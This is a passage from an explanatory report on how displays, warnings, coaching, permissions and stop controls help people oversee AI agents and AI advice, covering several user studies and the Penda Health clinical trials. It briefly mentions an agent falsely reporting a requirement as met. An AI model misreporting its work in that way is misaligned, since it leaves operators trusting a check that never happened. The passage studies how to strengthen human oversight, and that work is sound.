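Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from a moderate loss to a large gain. The published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy differed slightly because they wrongly rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one.

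People found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The display relied on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick, which may have reassured people. A course could teach operators to check the evidence behind a tick, but they would need less vigilance if the display checked that evidence independently.

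Warnings have also had mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) randomly assigned 400 people to see plain advice from GPT-4o or one of three altered versions. The altered versions added a reminder to verify the information, highlighted words the model generated with low confidence, or gave the reasoning without the answer. Participants answered each question alone, saw the advice and answered again. The table covers difficult logic questions on which their first answer differed from the advice. The last column is calculated from the other two.

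| What people saw | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Ability to tell them apart (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 34% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Reasoning without the answer | 63% | 42% | 0.53 |

Highlighting and the missing answer mostly made people reject more advice, both right and wrong, much as the short text on ChatGPT did for the Estonian students. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. It did so on logic questions but not when people estimated the number of beans in a jar, so the success may have been luck. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

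Giving people something to check looks more promising. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people more likely to accept a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Clickable sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The equivalent for an agent might be a link from its "backup completed" message to the backup file.

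In the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, design changes and other measures helped people rely on AI appropriately in seven, made things worse in five and had no explicit effect in six. So an employer has no more reason to trust an untested display than an untested training course. The case for permissions and undo is stronger because they can limit damage even when the operator makes the wrong decision.

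### Coaching and an AI tool in Nairobi

A study at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, combined training and coaching with AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to review clinicians' notes during patient visits. The tool showed green for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician could open, and red for a serious problem the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. Clinicians had to decide whether to act on these warnings, as an operator does when an automated monitor flags an agent's action, although here the AI was checking people's work rather than the other way around.

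*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. These clinicians were trained at the start but got no further encouragement to use it during the first month. For the next seven weeks, Penda added coaching, respected colleagues who promoted the tool, and reports showing each clinician how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. Independent doctors rated a sample of visits without knowing who had used the tool.

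| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Clinicians who had the whole package made 12.7% fewer treatment errors than clinicians who had no access to the tool. Because Penda assigned access at random, the package probably caused most of that difference. The 4.3% fall in the first month, which reflects the tool and the initial training together, was not statistically significant. Nobody had the tool without the training, so the study can't separate their effects.

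The coaching may not have caused the later improvement of about 8 points. That figure has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and Penda had also improved the tool during the first month. It adjusted the warnings to avoid needless alerts and cut the average response time to under three seconds, after finding that slow responses often arrived too late to be useful. Clinicians had more practice with the tool by then, too. To measure the effect of coaching alone, Penda would have had to give the improved tool to everyone in the AI group and coach a random half of them.

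There are some signs that the coaching helped. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. Their rate later fell to about 20%, while the other group's stayed near 40%. Coaches also persuaded clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because a warning about a prescription is little use once the patient has collected the medicine. A better tool alone could not have fixed this timing problem. However, coaching didn't work for everyone, as the clinicians who ignored the most warnings got worse again towards the end.

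OpenAI, which made the model, also funded the study and took part in the analysis. The drop in errors did not clearly improve patients' health. A later randomised trial of the tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, included 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts did rate the treatment plans as better when clinicians had the tool.

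Clinicians in that trial often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the experts thought their response was justified in only 28% of cases.

### Safeguards that need trained people

Whoever chooses an agent's permissions can choose badly. Suppose that narrow permissions would halve the fault rate, but only 70% of operators set them correctly. With the earlier figures, 32.5 faults get through on average. If training raises that share to 90%, the average falls to 27.5. This reduction of five faults is almost as large as the one the average course achieves by improving detection, and the skill is easier to teach because operators can follow a checklist.

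A company would do better still to make narrow permissions the default and have a few well-trained people approve exceptions. Most operators would then need to know only how to ask for more access, and the company could afford to train the few approvers properly.

Stopping an agent also takes design and practice. The software needs a stop control that works immediately and leaves the system in a known state, and operators need to have used it before so they don't spend the first minute of an emergency looking for it.

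Operators also have to be willing to stop an agent. An operator who expects a reprimand for halting a task that was going well will hesitate, even after a day of practice. Dyreborg and colleagues found that programmes that changed the organisation, or both the organisation and individual behaviour, had moderate to strong effects, particularly when they included engineering controls. For agents, that could mean giving operators a stop button, having them practise using it, and having managers promise not to penalise anyone for a reasonable false alarm.
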